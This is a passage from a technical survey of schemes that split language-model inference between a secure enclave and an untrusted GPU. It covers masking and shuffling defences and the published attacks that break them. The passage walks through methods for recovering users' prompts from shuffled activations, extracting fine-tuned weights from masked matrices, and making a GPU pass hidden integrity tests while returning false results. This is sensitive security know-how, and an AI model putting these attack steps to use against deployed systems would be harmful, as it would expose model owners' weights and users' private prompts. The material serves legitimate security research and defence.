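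ConvShatter's preparation and inference algorithms also contradict each other. The first draws one global mask and stores its correction for every layer. In the second, the enclave draws a new mask for each input but subtracts the stored correction, which belongs to a different mask, so the output is wrong. Using the global mask would make the output right, but every input would then get the same pad. Zheng and colleagues report that accuracy was exactly unchanged for all twelve combinations of network and dataset, so their software presumably differed from the written algorithm. It may have stored a correction for each new mask, reused one mask, or left masking out. The paper appears to be an unfinished draft (its abstract still has a reminder to fill in a percentage), so the contradiction could be a slip in the writing.

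The experiments don't settle the question because the attacks target the disguised weights, not the masked activations. The attacker's reported accuracy averaged only 0.56 times the black-box baseline. A competent attacker can match that baseline against any defence, so a ratio below 1 mostly shows that the attack was weak.

### Shuffled activations

Shuffling activations is another way to hide them that takes little computation. *PermLLM* (2024) does this in a protocol where a user and a model's owner run a language model jointly, without an enclave, and neither is meant to learn the other's secrets. The paper acknowledges that the protocol is not provably secure in the information-theoretic sense. It bases its case for security on the number of possible shuffles, which is above 2^117 for models with at least 32 attention heads. In *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, a blog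 post from the company Ritual, Pal, Choi and colleagues put the number of possible orders for a list of 1,000 values at about 10^2567.

Having many keys is necessary for perfect secrecy but not sufficient. If an enclave shuffles the activations (10, 7), the attacker may not know which came first but still learns that the values are 7 and 10. A one-time pad hides the values as well as their order.

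Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, the research paper behind the Ritual post, used this leftover information to recover users' prompts. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In most current models, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. An attacker who has the model's weights can therefore work through the prompt from the start:

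1. Run the model on every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, until the activations match those recorded for the first position.
2. Keep that token and try every possible second token in the same way.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

If the values within each position have been shuffled, the attacker sorts both lists before comparing them. For example, (0.2, −0.7, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, −0.7) both become (−0.7, 0.2, 0.4). If the positions are shuffled as well, he compares each candidate with every recorded position, because he doesn't know which one belongs to the first token.

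The attacker doesn't have to search through the shuffles. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible prompts of 50 tokens, but the attack needs at most 5 million trials because it recovers one token at a time. Thomas and colleagues used a language model to suggest likely next tokens, which reduced the search to about 100 trials per position and the whole attack to around two minutes. Because repeated runs on a GPU can give slightly different activations, they accepted any match within a small distance.

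In tests on one Gemma 2 model and one Llama 3.1 model without shuffling, the attack recovered 99.7% to 100% of 1,000 prompts word for word, depending on the layer. Thomas and colleagues describe the results with shuffling as nearly perfect. Pal and colleagues mention slightly fewer complete recoveries when both values and positions are shuffled, although much of the text in the incomplete recoveries was still readable.

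The attack applies to three published schemes, *PermLLM*, STIP and Centaur. *PermLLM* considers an attacker who tries all possible inputs, but assumes this would take exponential computing power. It also notes that its protocol gives the shuffled values to the user, not the model's owner. This still offers some protection, since a user gains nothing by recovering his own prompt. The security arguments for STIP and Centaur relied on a theorem about distance correlation, a statistical measure of how strongly two sets of values depend on each other. Thomas and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to language models.

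*Hidden No More*, a 2025 conference paper by the same group, reports that vocabulary matching also remained effective against several defences that add noise to the values. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) includes vocabulary matching among the attacks it considers against its own scheme, which combines shuffled tokens with noisy, transformed weights.

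### What fresh pads cost

True one-time pads take up a lot of space. In a layer with a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix and 4-byte values, the pad r and the correction g(r) each have 4,096 values and take 16 KiB, so the enclave uses up 32 KiB for every token that passes through the layer. A language model with 32 blocks and seven such matrices in each has 224 of these layers, so it needs about 7.3 MB per token, or 7.3 GB for a conversation of 1,000 tokens.

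Saini and colleagues report that Arm's TrustZone typically has 16 to 64 MB of protected memory on phones. Even 64 MB would hold pads for only eight tokens, with no room left for the program. The enclave can regenerate r from a seed, as *Slalom* does, and keep the encrypted corrections on disk. This halves the storage to about 3.7 MB per token, which the enclave must then read from disk for each token.

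The enclave also has to compute the corrections, and multiplying r by the weight matrix takes as much work as multiplying h by it. Preparing pads therefore moves the enclave's work earlier without reducing the total. This helps if the device is idle for long periods and then has to answer quickly, which is the pattern of use Tramèr and Boneh had in mind. It doesn't help a device that runs a language model all day.

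If the enclave has no stored pads and computes each correction when it is needed, most of the GPU's benefit disappears. Saini and colleagues measured this on an Intel SGX enclave with LLaMA-3 8B, padding the input of one large matrix in each of the model's 32 blocks. Computing the correction took over 70 milliseconds per matrix, or more than two seconds per token for the whole model. With a 128-token prompt, the first word of the answer appeared after 187 seconds.

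The same measurement took 3.61 seconds with a shortcut. At start-up, the enclave generates a small fixed set of K secret noise vectors, n₁ to n_K, and computes the correction for each one. For every new activation it picks fresh random coefficients α₁ to α_K and combines them:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

Since the layer is linear, the same coefficients combine the stored corrections into the correction for m. With K = 10, the table for each of these matrices takes 0.7 MB, compared with 224 MB for the matrix itself, and computing a correction takes 0.23 milliseconds. Each mask looks new because its coefficients are new, but all the masks are combinations of the same ten vectors.

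### What an attacker learns from reused pads

The simplest mistake is to use the same pad twice. Suppose the enclave adds the pad (200, 90) to the activations (10, 7) and again to (12, 4), modulo 257. The GPU receives (210, 97) and then (212, 94). Subtracting the first message from the second cancels the pad and gives the attacker (2, −3), the difference between the two sets of activations. If he already knows one set, he can recover the pad and read the other.

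Masks built from a fixed set of vectors fail in a similar way, even though the enclave may never send the same mask twice. For example, the enclave might mask three activations with random multiples of a single secret vector, (1, 4, 2), modulo 257. If the attacker can get the enclave to mask three zeros, he sees the mask itself, which is (100, 143, 200) when the multiple is 100. He can then work out that, modulo 257, the second entry of every mask is four times the first and the third is twice the first.

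Now the enclave masks the activations (10, 7, 3) with the multiple 50. The mask is (50, 200, 100), and the GPU receives (60, 207, 103). Without knowing the multiple, the attacker can subtract four times the first number from the second, which gives 207 − 240 = −33, and twice the first from the third, which gives 103 − 120 = −17. The true activations give the same results, since 7 − 40 = −33 and 3 − 20 = −17. The mask still hides the first activation, but anyone who learns or guesses it can calculate the other two.

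If a layer takes d activations and the enclave builds its masks from K vectors, the masks occupy a K-dimensional subspace, and the attacker can find d − K independent combinations of the activations that the masks do not affect. In the matrix that Saini and colleagues studied, d is 14,336 and K is 10, so 14,326 combinations are exposed. By Shannon's count, p^K possible masks are far too few to give perfect secrecy to p^d possible sets of activations. The scheme also lacks computational secrecy, because an attacker can find the exposed combinations with ordinary linear algebra.

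### The attack by Saini and colleagues

The main target was a scheme modelled on TransLinkGuard. It locks each weight matrix by secretly shuffling its rows, so the enclave has to shuffle the activations the same way before sending them to the GPU. The mask is meant to hide this shuffle. The attacker controls the GPU, so he can choose the values it sends to the enclave.

The attacker first gives the enclave all-zero activations slightly more than K times. The enclave sends back only the shuffled masks, and from these he works out which combinations cancel every mask. He then gives the enclave a vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, cancels the mask, and sees where the 1 has moved. Repeating this for each position reveals the whole shuffle, and with it the original order of the weights.

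The attack took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B. At that rate, all 32 layers would take at least three hours. One layer of LLaMA-3.1 405B, which is about fifty times larger, took about 101 minutes. The program used only one processor thread, so an attacker could go faster. The stolen copy of the smaller model scored the same as the original on a school mathematics test. It also ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it didn't need the enclave. Unlike most attacks on split deployments, this one works without a public checkpoint.

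Simple repairs did not stop the attack. Saini and colleagues tried building each mask from a random selection of the stored vectors, but the masks stayed in the same subspace and the attacker only needed more samples. Increasing K lengthened the attack only in proportion, and a 128 MB enclave has room for at most about 56 vectors per layer for LLaMA-3 8B, and in practice fewer. Keeping K secret did not work either, because the attacker can collect masks until new ones stop adding directions and then count the directions to find K.

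The result is strong evidence against using a fixed set of vectors but weaker evidence against TransLinkGuard as published. Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulation of the protocol. They list TransLinkGuard, ShadowNet, GroupCover and TEESlice as schemes that would need a fixed set to handle large language models efficiently, not as schemes that openly use one. The attacker also has to feed chosen values to the enclave, whereas many security analyses assume an honest-but-curious attacker who only watches. An enclave might notice thousands of strange queries and shut down. Saini and colleagues did not test such monitoring, but they argue that it would leave the underlying flaw in place.

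The schemes Soter and TSQP do use a fixed set, for hidden test inputs that let the enclave check whether the GPU is computing correctly. An attacker who only records traffic can find the subspace that the test inputs share and then recognise each one. The GPU can then return correct results for the tests and false results for everything else. The attack defeats the check on the results in both schemes but does not by itself reveal the weights.

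### Where fresh pads could come from

As an alternative, Saini and colleagues discuss having a trusted server prepare single-use pads and send them to the enclave. This restores the proof but makes the device depend on a network connection. For the 224-layer model, a device that generates ten tokens per second would use about 73 MB of pads and corrections every second, or half that if the server and the enclave share a seed for r. The server would also have to multiply every pad by every weight matrix, which is as much matrix work as running those layers on the user's prompt. The owner would therefore pay for nearly all the computing that moving the model to the customer's device was supposed to save, although the customer's prompts would stay on the device.

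## Masks for offloaded weights: their cost and the attempts to prove them secure

Fresh pads hide the activations but not the weights on the GPU. In principle, the enclave could hide the weights the same way, by giving the GPU W + R, where R is a secret random matrix. In modular arithmetic, the same secrecy proof would apply. The difficulty is the computation needed to undo the mask.

### The cost of a fully random mask

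Let X be the activations of m tokens, written as m rows of n numbers, and let W have n rows and n columns. The GPU computes

X(W + R) = XW + XR

and the enclave has to subtract XR. With one token and n = 4,096, XW takes about 16.8 million multiplications. If every entry of R is random, XR takes 16.8 million too, and the enclave might as well have computed XW itself.

The enclave can compute the corrections for masked activations in advance, as in *SpliTEE* (2026), but it can't do the same for XR, the correction for masked weights, because XR depends on the user's input. It can't offload XR to the GPU either, because an attacker who has both R and W + R can subtract R to recover W. A second GPU would help only if the customer couldn't read both.

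Perfect secrecy is also limited by the enclave's memory. By Shannon's counting argument, it would need a secret as large as the private part of W, and an enclave with room for that could usually hold the private weights themselves. A small enclave could generate the mask R from a short AES seed, which would give only computational secrecy, but it would still have to multiply X by R.

Designers therefore give R enough structure to make the correction efficient, and the attacker may be able to exploit the same structure. Zhou and colleagues observed such leaks in the efficient masks they examined. They did not prove that every efficient mask must leak, and a 2025 construction, described below, suggests that some need not.

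### Four cheap masks

Zhou and colleagues show that the weight masks in seven published schemes can all be built from four operations. In the table, Π is a secret reordering, D holds one secret multiplier per column, S is a matrix with almost all entries zero, and A and B are thin matrices with r columns each.

| Mask | GPU receives | Enclave's correction per token | What stays unchanged | Schemes |
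|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | WΠ | Move n numbers, no arithmetic | Every column, though in a new place | TransLinkGuard |
| Scaling | WD | n divisions | The direction of every column | SOTER, TSQP |
| Sparse | W + S | One multiplication per non-zero entry of S | Nearly every weight | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Low-rank | W + ABᵀ | About 2nr multiplications | Each column outside r hidden directions | LoRO |

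ArrowCloak combines a low-rank mask with scaling and permutation.

Scaling a column preserves its direction, which is the set of ratios between its entries. Scaling the fine-tuned columns (2.1, 0.9) and (5.0, −3.2) from the earlier example by 10 and 2 gives (21, 9) and (10, −6.4), but the first entry of the first column is still 2.33 times the second. A low-rank mask with r = 1 instead adds a different multiple of one secret column to each. If the secret column is (1, 1) and the multiples are 3 and 7, the GPU receives (5.1, 3.9) and (12.0, 3.8). Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 1.2 and 8.2, the same as before masking. The attacker has to work out the secret column to know which combination to take. Once the attacker knows the secret columns, a mask with r = 4 on columns of 4,096 entries leaves 4,092 independent combinations of each column exposed, a weakness that reused pads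 share.

SOTER uses the simplest form of scaling, multiplying a whole layer by a single number, while TSQP combines scaling with a specially trained "dissimilar" version of the model. TransLinkGuard reorders the weights of adjacent layers differently, and its enclave rearranges each layer's output into the order the next layer uses. NNSplitter changes only about 0.002% of the weights and Magnitude about 1%. LoRO changes all of them, but its mask is the product of two thin matrices.

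In *ShadowNet* (2020), the GPU runs convolutions on transformed filters and the enclave restores the results. Zhou and colleagues describe the transformation as a permutation with random scaling, together with a dense additive mask. Undoing a dense mask would normally take too much computation, so ShadowNet reduces the work by exposing some information about the mask to the GPU, where the attacker can read it.

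Corrections that need few multiplications can still be slow. Zhou and colleagues timed the masks on one 768-by-768 layer of BERT-Base, a small language model, with 768 tokens. The GPU multiplied the matrices in about 0.25 milliseconds. The enclave then needed 0.87 milliseconds to undo scaling, 4.1 for a permutation, 7.4 for a sparse mask, and between 3 and 9.5 for low-rank masks with r from 1 to 4. A full block of the network under ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds, including 6 for the GPU's arithmetic. Most of the rest was spent moving data and correcting results. The prototype ran Python inside the enclave, so a commercial version should be faster. The timings compare the masks only with each other, not with running the block entirely in the enclave, so they don't show how much time the split saves.

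### Combining masks

Stacking many masks adds less than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues prove that any sequence of the four operations can be rewritten as

(W + S + L)DΠ

where L is a low-rank mask. Two permutations in a row make one permutation. Scaling a low-rank mask gives another low-rank mask, and adding two of them gives a third whose rank is at most the sum of theirs. They call this form the "security boundary" of the four masks. The name could suggest a limit on what attackers can do, but the theorem only identifies the most general scheme that these masks can make.

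According to the composition theorem, weights protected by two masks together are no easier to extract than weights protected by either alone. The theorem requires an efficient simulator, a program that turns everything an attacker would see under one mask into what they would see under both, without knowing the private weights. An attacker who faces only one mask could then run the simulator and use any attack that works on the combination.

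This condition is easy to meet when the masks are random and independent of the weights. For example, anyone who receives scaled columns can shuffle them. The condition can fail when a mask depends on the weights, as when a designer hides the largest 1% of the weights and then scales the columns. Someone who sees only the scaled columns cannot tell exactly which weights were largest, so they cannot reproduce the combination and the theorem does not apply.

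Even where the theorem applies, it is little help if both masks are weak, and Zhou and colleagues then broke the combination of all four.

None of the four masks mixes columns of W with each other, so Zhou and colleagues propose making each exposed column a secret combination of two original ones, and treating the rows similarly. Undoing the column mixing took 11.6 milliseconds on their test layer. GroupCover, a 2024 scheme, also mixes columns, but chooses which ones by how close they are. Since fine-tuned columns usually stay close to those in the public checkpoint, the checkpoint may help an attacker guess the groups.

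### ArrowCloak and Learning with Errors

ArrowCloak comes from *Game of Arrows*, a 2025 paper by Pengli Wang and others, who had broken several earlier schemes by matching the directions of masked columns to those in the public checkpoint. They designed ArrowCloak to hide the directions. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, set out the construction:

1. Combine the private columns, using secret coefficients, into one secret vector v.
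2. Replace each column wᵢ with dᵢwᵢ + cᵢv, where dᵢ and cᵢ are secret numbers.
3. Shuffle the resulting columns and give them to the GPU.

Suppose the private columns are (2, 1) and (5, −3), and v is their sum, (7, −2). With d = 2 and c = 1, the first column becomes (11, 0). With d = 3 and c = 2, the second becomes (29, −13). For the activations (1, 2), the GPU returns 11 and 3. The enclave multiplies the activations by v to get 3, then uses this to recover the true outputs, (11 − 3)/2 = 4 and (3 − 2 × 3)/3 = −1. The correction takes little computation because the enclave multiplies by v only once for all columns.

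*Game of Arrows* also argued that recovering the weights is hard because it amounts to Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem on which much modern cryptography depends. In LWE, someone chooses a modulus p and a secret list of numbers s, then publishes many samples. Each sample consists of a uniformly random list a and the number

b = a·s + e mod p

where a·s multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and e is a small random error. With p = 97, s = (4, 9), a = (20, 33) and e = 1, for instance, b is 377 + 1 reduced modulo 97, or 87. The task is to find s. Without the errors, school algebra would solve it. With them, and with long enough lists, cryptographers believe the problem is infeasible. The modulus matters too. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, without the wrap-around, ordinary least-squares fitting solves the problem efficiently under mild conditions.

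The ArrowCloak argument starts from an identity. Let T be the secret matrix that undoes the mask, so that multiplying the masked weights by T gives the private weights. Then

public weights = masked weights × T + (public weights − private weights)

This has the same form as an LWE sample. The public weights correspond to b, the masked weights to a, T to s, and the change made by fine-tuning to the error e. Liu and colleagues found three faults in the argument.

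The reduction runs in the wrong direction. Proving that ArrowCloak is at least as hard to break as LWE requires turning any LWE problem into an ArrowCloak problem whose solution also solves the original. *Game of Arrows* instead rewrote ArrowCloak to look like LWE, which doesn't show that ArrowCloak is hard, because an easy problem can often be written as a special case of a hard one. For example, sorting a list of numbers is the same as finding the shortest route through towns along a straight road, and sorting is easy even though route planning is hard in general. Liu and colleagues consider this fault enough to invalidate the claim.

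The argument's scaling is also inconsistent. LWE uses integers, so the argument multiplies each matrix by a large scale factor and rounds the result. With a scale factor of 256, the left side of the equation 1.5 = 0.5 × 3 becomes 384, but the right side becomes 128 × 768 = 98,304, which is 256 times too large. Reducing both sides modulo p does not remove the extra factor, and the published argument neither corrects it nor accounts for the rounding errors that a correction would add.

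Finally, the numbers in ArrowCloak don't have the distributions that LWE assumes. The lists a in LWE are uniformly random and independent of the errors. In ArrowCloak, the masked weights and the fine-tuning changes both depend on the private weights, and T has a special structure because it undoes a structured mask. *Game of Arrows* used histograms and statistical tests to check that the fine-tuning changes resembled LWE errors. Those tests were run only on the fine-tuning changes, so they could not detect a dependence between the changes and the masked weights.

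Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a scheme may still be secure when its proof fails, but they also built an attack that recovers the weights in practice.

### What SLIP can prove

*SLIP* (2024) describes its protocol as "provably secure" and reports no loss of accuracy. The protocol uses matrix decomposition to split the weights into a sum, W = W₁ + W₂. The secure machine keeps W₁, which is chosen to contain the most sensitive part of the model while needing little computation, and the untrusted machine receives W₂.

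The attacker sees W₂, which is W with the mask −W₁ added. Unlike a random mask, W₁ comes from the private weights, and the designers choose it to remove what the attacker would want most.

SLIP pads its activations, and if the pads are fresh, a theorem can establish that the messages between the two machines reveal nothing beyond W₂. That theorem would not show that W₂ is safe to reveal, because an outsider in the simulation test could fake the attacker's view only if the designer had already listed W₂ as something the scheme leaks.

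Experiments are needed to determine whether a thief could rebuild a useful model from W₂ and a public checkpoint, and the answer may vary with the model, the size of W₁ and the thief's data. The messages can therefore be provably confidential even though the protection of the weights remains heuristic.

### Does a cheap mask have to leak?

*Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) proves a lower limit on how much a low-rank mask leaks when used on its own. The proof assumes that the secret matrix is uniformly random modulo a prime p and that the user chooses the mask independently of it. The paper measures leakage as the strongest correlation between any function of the secret matrix and any function of the masked one, which would be zero under perfect secrecy. With a mask of rank r, the leakage is always at least 1/(2p^r), and two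 simple ways of choosing the mask keep it to at most 1/p^r. Adding secret reordering or scaling does not lower the limit. Some leakage is unavoidable because adding a mask of rank r changes the rank of a matrix by at most r, so the masked matrix always reveals something about the original's rank.

The permitted leak can be tiny. Modulo 2, with r = 10, an attacker's chance of guessing one chosen entry rises from 50% to less than 50.05%, even with unlimited computing power. This small increase is not reassuring for trained weights, because they are not uniformly random and the attacker has the public checkpoint.

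Cohen and colleagues give a version of the guarantee for other distributions, which weakens as the secret becomes more predictable. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix with a 24-bit modulus, if the attacker can rule out half the possible values of each weight, the bound on the attacker's advantage grows by a factor of 2^500,000. Even a mask of rank 998 shrinks it by a factor of only 2^23,952. The resulting bound is far above 100%, so it rules out no attack. An attacker with a checkpoint close to the private model can probably rule out much more than half the values. If only one plausible matrix lies within rank r of the masked one, the attacker can identify it exactly.

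Adding a sparse mask changes the picture. Braverman and Newman (2025), in *Practical Secure Delegated Linear Algebra with Trapdoored Matrices*, use masks of the form

R = HL + S

where H has few columns, L has few rows and S is sparse. Their proof depends on Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), a relative of LWE in which the errors are rare instead of small. Someone receives a random matrix and a list of numbers. The list is either uniformly random or a secret combination of the matrix's columns with a few entries changed at random. The LPN assumption is that no efficient program can tell which. If it holds, each column of R looks uniformly random, and so does W + R, whatever W is. The attacker then learns nothing usable from the masked weights, although the mask is cheap to undo.

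A theorem that every cheap mask leaks something an efficient attacker can use would therefore imply that LPN is easy.

R has the same two components, one low-rank and one sparse, as the masks that Zhou and colleagues broke. But Braverman and Newman use exact arithmetic, in a system such as the integers modulo p, and the changed entries in S can take any value in that system. The rank must also be large enough to make LPN hard, whereas the low-rank masks that Zhou and colleagues timed had ranks of 1, 2 and 4.

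The larger rank means the enclave must do more work to undo the mask. To use made-up numbers, if LPN required a rank of 500 and 40 non-zero entries in each row of S, undoing the mask on a 4,096-by-4,096 layer would take the enclave about a quarter of the work of computing the layer. Braverman and Newman designed the scheme for a weak computer that rents a powerful server, which is mathematically equivalent to an enclave beside a GPU. They report that the basic version reduces the weak computer's work when the matrices are large.

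MOSAIC, a preprint that Chiang and colleagues released on 31 July 2026, applies a similar idea to large language models. Cohen and colleagues describe a scheme that combines low-rank factors with additional noise, gives computational secrecy and returns approximate results. According to a one-line summary from zkSecurity, MOSAIC's security depends on LWE and LPN, so its secrecy claim is conditional on those problems being hard at the sizes it uses. Reviewers will need to check the direction of the reduction, the arithmetic and the distributions, as Liu and colleagues did for ArrowCloak. Chiang and colleagues know of at least one such pitfall, since they independently fault ArrowCloak's LWE argument in an appendix, but outside cryptographers have had little time to examine MOSAIC's argument.

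The best available overhead figures come from *Maverick* (2026), which describes a competing system that does not hide the weights. It compares that system with MOSAIC on Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model. MOSAIC needed one trusted H200 GPU and three untrusted ones, because its masked weights take up about 290 GB, or roughly four bytes per weight. The untrusted GPUs spent 479 milliseconds on each generated token, which limits output to about two tokens per second, while Maverick's single untrusted GPU spent 22 milliseconds. Maverick's developers have an interest in the comparison, but they used MOSAIC's own code and benchmark, in MOSAIC's faster mode. Both systems assume a data centre with a trusted GPU, so the result doesn't make provable weight masks usable on phones.

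### Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation

Homomorphic encryption, an established cryptographic method, can also hide weights from the GPU. The GPU would multiply encrypted weights, and the enclave would decrypt only the results. The common schemes have proofs that reduce a variant of LWE to breaking the encryption, whereas ArrowCloak's argument lacked a reduction in this direction.

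The obstacle is the time and memory that encrypted computation requires. Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026) explain that CKKS, the main scheme for this purpose, has no built-in matrix multiplication, so matrix products take up most of the time in an encrypted transformer. A newer scheme, GL, has it built in, but its keys and encrypted data are so large that a direct GPU version would need terabytes of graphics memory for even a small language model. Their framework, *Terrazzo*, runs GL on GPUs within tighter memory limits.

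Multi-party computation splits each secret number into random shares and gives them to different parties, who compute together without revealing their shares. Keeping the weights secret adds much more work. If activations x are split into x₁ + x₂ and the weights W are public, each party multiplies its own share by W and sends nothing. If the weights are also split, into W₁ + W₂, the product includes x₁W₂ and x₂W₁, whose factors belong to different parties. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) notes that every linear layer would then need communication and Beaver triples, which are sets of random numbers prepared in advance for multiplying shared secrets.

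*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure models offered as online services, reports that PUMA was the first such system evaluated on a model with seven billion parameters and took about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. Most evaluations in the survey stop at models the size of BERT, and delays remain orders of magnitude above those of unprotected models. PUMA uses three parties and assumes they all follow the protocol. The model's provider must also take part in every computation, so a customer's device could not answer offline.

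## Attacks on masked weights from 2025 to 2026

Between August 2025 and September 2026, four papers broke masks for offloaded weights. The masks' designers had reported that attacks on them failed. Three of the four papers also proposed a new mask and reported that it resisted attacks. Later papers have broken two of those masks, and the third appeared only in September 2026.

### The test that early masks passed

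Before 2025, designers commonly tested a weight mask by training a surrogate model from the disguised weights on a small set of labelled examples. They took the surrogate's poor performance as a sign that the mask worked. Zhou and colleagues repeated this test on five published masks, and the surrogates averaged about 40% accuracy. An attacker who ignored the disguised weights and trained the public checkpoint on the same examples averaged 62.5%.

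The attacker in the designers' test would therefore have done better without reading the GPU's memory. Attackers in this test use the shuffled weights without trying to restore their order, so they get a useless network even when the order is easy to restore.

### Directions that survive scaling and shuffling

A column of 768 weights is like an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. Multiplying the column by a positive number changes the arrow's length, and shuffling changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes where it points. The cosine of the angle between a private column w and a public column u is

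cos = (w·u) / (|w| |u|)

If the GPU holds dw instead of w, the number d appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

The two columns from the earlier examples show how an attacker can use this. The public checkpoint has columns (2, 1) and (5, −3), which fine-tuning changes to (2.1, 0.9) and (5.0, −3.2). The enclave multiplies these by 10 and 2 and swaps them, so the GPU holds (10, −6.4) and (21, 9). The public column (2, 1) is at an angle of 59° to (10, −6.4) and 3° to (21, 9). The public column (5, −3) is at 2° to (10, −6.4) and 54° to (21, 9). The attacker can therefore undo the swap by pairing each public column with the GPU column at the smallest angle to it.

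The attacker can then estimate the scale by comparing lengths. The column (21, 9) is 10.2 times as long as (2, 1), and dividing it by 10.2 gives about (2.06, 0.88). This estimate has exactly the same direction as the private column, including the change made by fine-tuning, and only its length is slightly wrong.

Real layers are easier to match than this example, because two unrelated arrows in 768 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine distance, which is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles. The distance between a private column and the public column it came from averaged 0.0006, or about 2°. The nearest wrong column was at 0.80 and a random one at 0.995. They argue that training cannot move the weights far because a fine-tuned model has to reuse the checkpoint's general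 abilities. Removing the resemblance would therefore mean giving up much of the benefit of starting from a checkpoint.

ArrowMatch matches directions in this way, then trains the model briefly to correct the lengths, using less than 1% of the original training data. It was tested on four models and seven datasets against SOTER, ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard, TSQP and Tempo (which also scales and shuffles). The surrogates' accuracy averaged 1.67 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 times when the whole model was exposed. By that measure, the attack removed about 96% of the protection that hiding the whole model would give. The average includes TSQP, even though TSQP trains the model specifically to look unlike the checkpoint.

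### ArrowCloak's shared direction

ArrowCloak, the defence that Wang and colleagues proposed alongside ArrowMatch, scales each column of a layer, adds a multiple of one secret vector, and shuffles the columns. In their tests, a model protected by ArrowCloak leaked only about 10% more under ArrowMatch than a fully enclosed model did under attack. The distance between a column's directions before and after masking was over 900 times larger than under earlier schemes. On a machine with an Intel SGX enclave, inference with ArrowCloak was 2.83 times faster than running the whole model inside the enclave.

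These results show that ArrowMatch does not work on ArrowCloak. But the tests compared columns one at a time, and ArrowCloak's weakness is in what the masks on different columns share.

A mask built from one secret vector, such as ArrowCloak's v, hides a column in only one dimension. In the other 767 dimensions of a 768-entry column, ArrowCloak applies only scaling and shuffling, so an attacker who has found v can again match columns by direction.

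ArrowCloak constructs v in a way that makes it easy to find. In the released code, the secret coefficients that combine the layer's columns into v run from 0 to 4. If a layer has 768 columns that are about equally long and unrelated to each other, v will be roughly 68 times as long as a typical column. Every exposed column then contains a large multiple of this long vector. Singular value decomposition finds the direction in which the exposed columns vary most, which here is almost exactly the direction of v.

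Liu and colleagues turned this into an attack called ArrowRevelio. Their estimate of v was off by at most 0.032° in any layer of the three models where they measured the error. They also proved that, under stated conditions, the estimate improves as layers get wider, because the mask's contribution grows at least quadratically with the number of columns, while the weights' contribution grows only linearly.

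A smaller mask would probably not help. If each mask were perpendicular to the column it covers and only as long as that column, the exposed column would be at 45° to its public counterpart and still close to 90° from the others, so ArrowMatch could pair the exposed column with its counterpart without removing the mask first.

Once the columns are matched, each exposed column provides 768 equations with only two unknowns, the column's scale and the amount of v. The attacker estimates these two numbers by using the public column in place of the private one, then subtracts the mask from the exposed column and divides by the scale. The result keeps nearly all of the owner's fine-tuning because it comes from the exposed column.

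ArrowRevelio uses no queries and no labelled data. Across six models, it returned 99.92 to 100% of the columns to their original positions. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points. A rebuilt model that outlines polyps in medical images agreed with its original on 98.35% of its output. Two rebuilt image generators matched their originals less exactly. They kept the main subject of a picture but changed details such as accessories and backgrounds. The whole attack on BERT-Base took 11.5 seconds.

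The experiment also tested the checks that Wang and colleagues had offered to support their hardness argument from Learning with Errors. BERT passed the checks in all 73 protected layers, but ArrowRevelio still recovered every column position, so passing them gave no protection. Most of the models did not pass. In ViT-B/16, a standard image classifier, only one of 48 layers passed the test for a bell-shaped distribution of fine-tuning changes.

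The attack depends on having the right public checkpoint. It matched every column when it used the exact version of GPT-2 that the owner had started from, but only 0.09% of columns when it used an independently trained GPT-2. In the second case, the rebuilt model's accuracy fell to 51.83% on a task with two possible answers. An attacker can tell whether a checkpoint is the right one without seeing the private weights, because the right checkpoint gives each exposed column one clearly best match, while a wrong one gives many equally poor matches.

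### Adding more mask directions

An obvious fix is to use many secret vectors instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, where each mask vector has 768 entries. They also calculated how much arithmetic the enclave would need to undo the mask, as a share of what it would need to run the protected layers itself.

| Secret vectors per layer | Column positions recovered | Agreement with the original | Enclave's share of the arithmetic |
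|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker can estimate the number of vectors from the exposed matrix, because the strength of the matrix's directions drops sharply beyond that number. The estimate was correct in every layer tested.

The columns stay easy to match because 512 secret mask vectors still leave 256 unmasked dimensions, enough to tell 768 columns apart. The rebuilt model gets worse because the attacker cannot separate the private weights from the mask inside the masked dimensions, so the fitting formula uses the public checkpoint's values there. The attacker therefore loses the owner's fine-tuning in one of the 768 dimensions when there is one mask vector, and in two-thirds of them when there are 512.

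At that point, agreement is no better than chance, but the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. At 64 vectors, the owner saves seven-eighths of the arithmetic, but the thief gets a model that agrees with the original on more than 95% of reviews. None of the settings in the table gives both useful savings and strong protection.

Even the 48.05% figure may overstate how well the defence works. ArrowRevelio makes no queries, whereas most attackers in this literature are allowed to train on a small labelled set. Such an attacker could start from the partly recovered model and would probably do at least as well as the black-box baseline.

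### LoRO and the use of several recordings

*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) also attacked earlier schemes before proposing its own. Attackers reached at least 3.37 times the baseline accuracy against the earlier schemes, but a reported 0.94 times against LoRO, which hides the weights behind low-rank masks. Inference with LoRO took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times as long when the whole model ran in the enclave.

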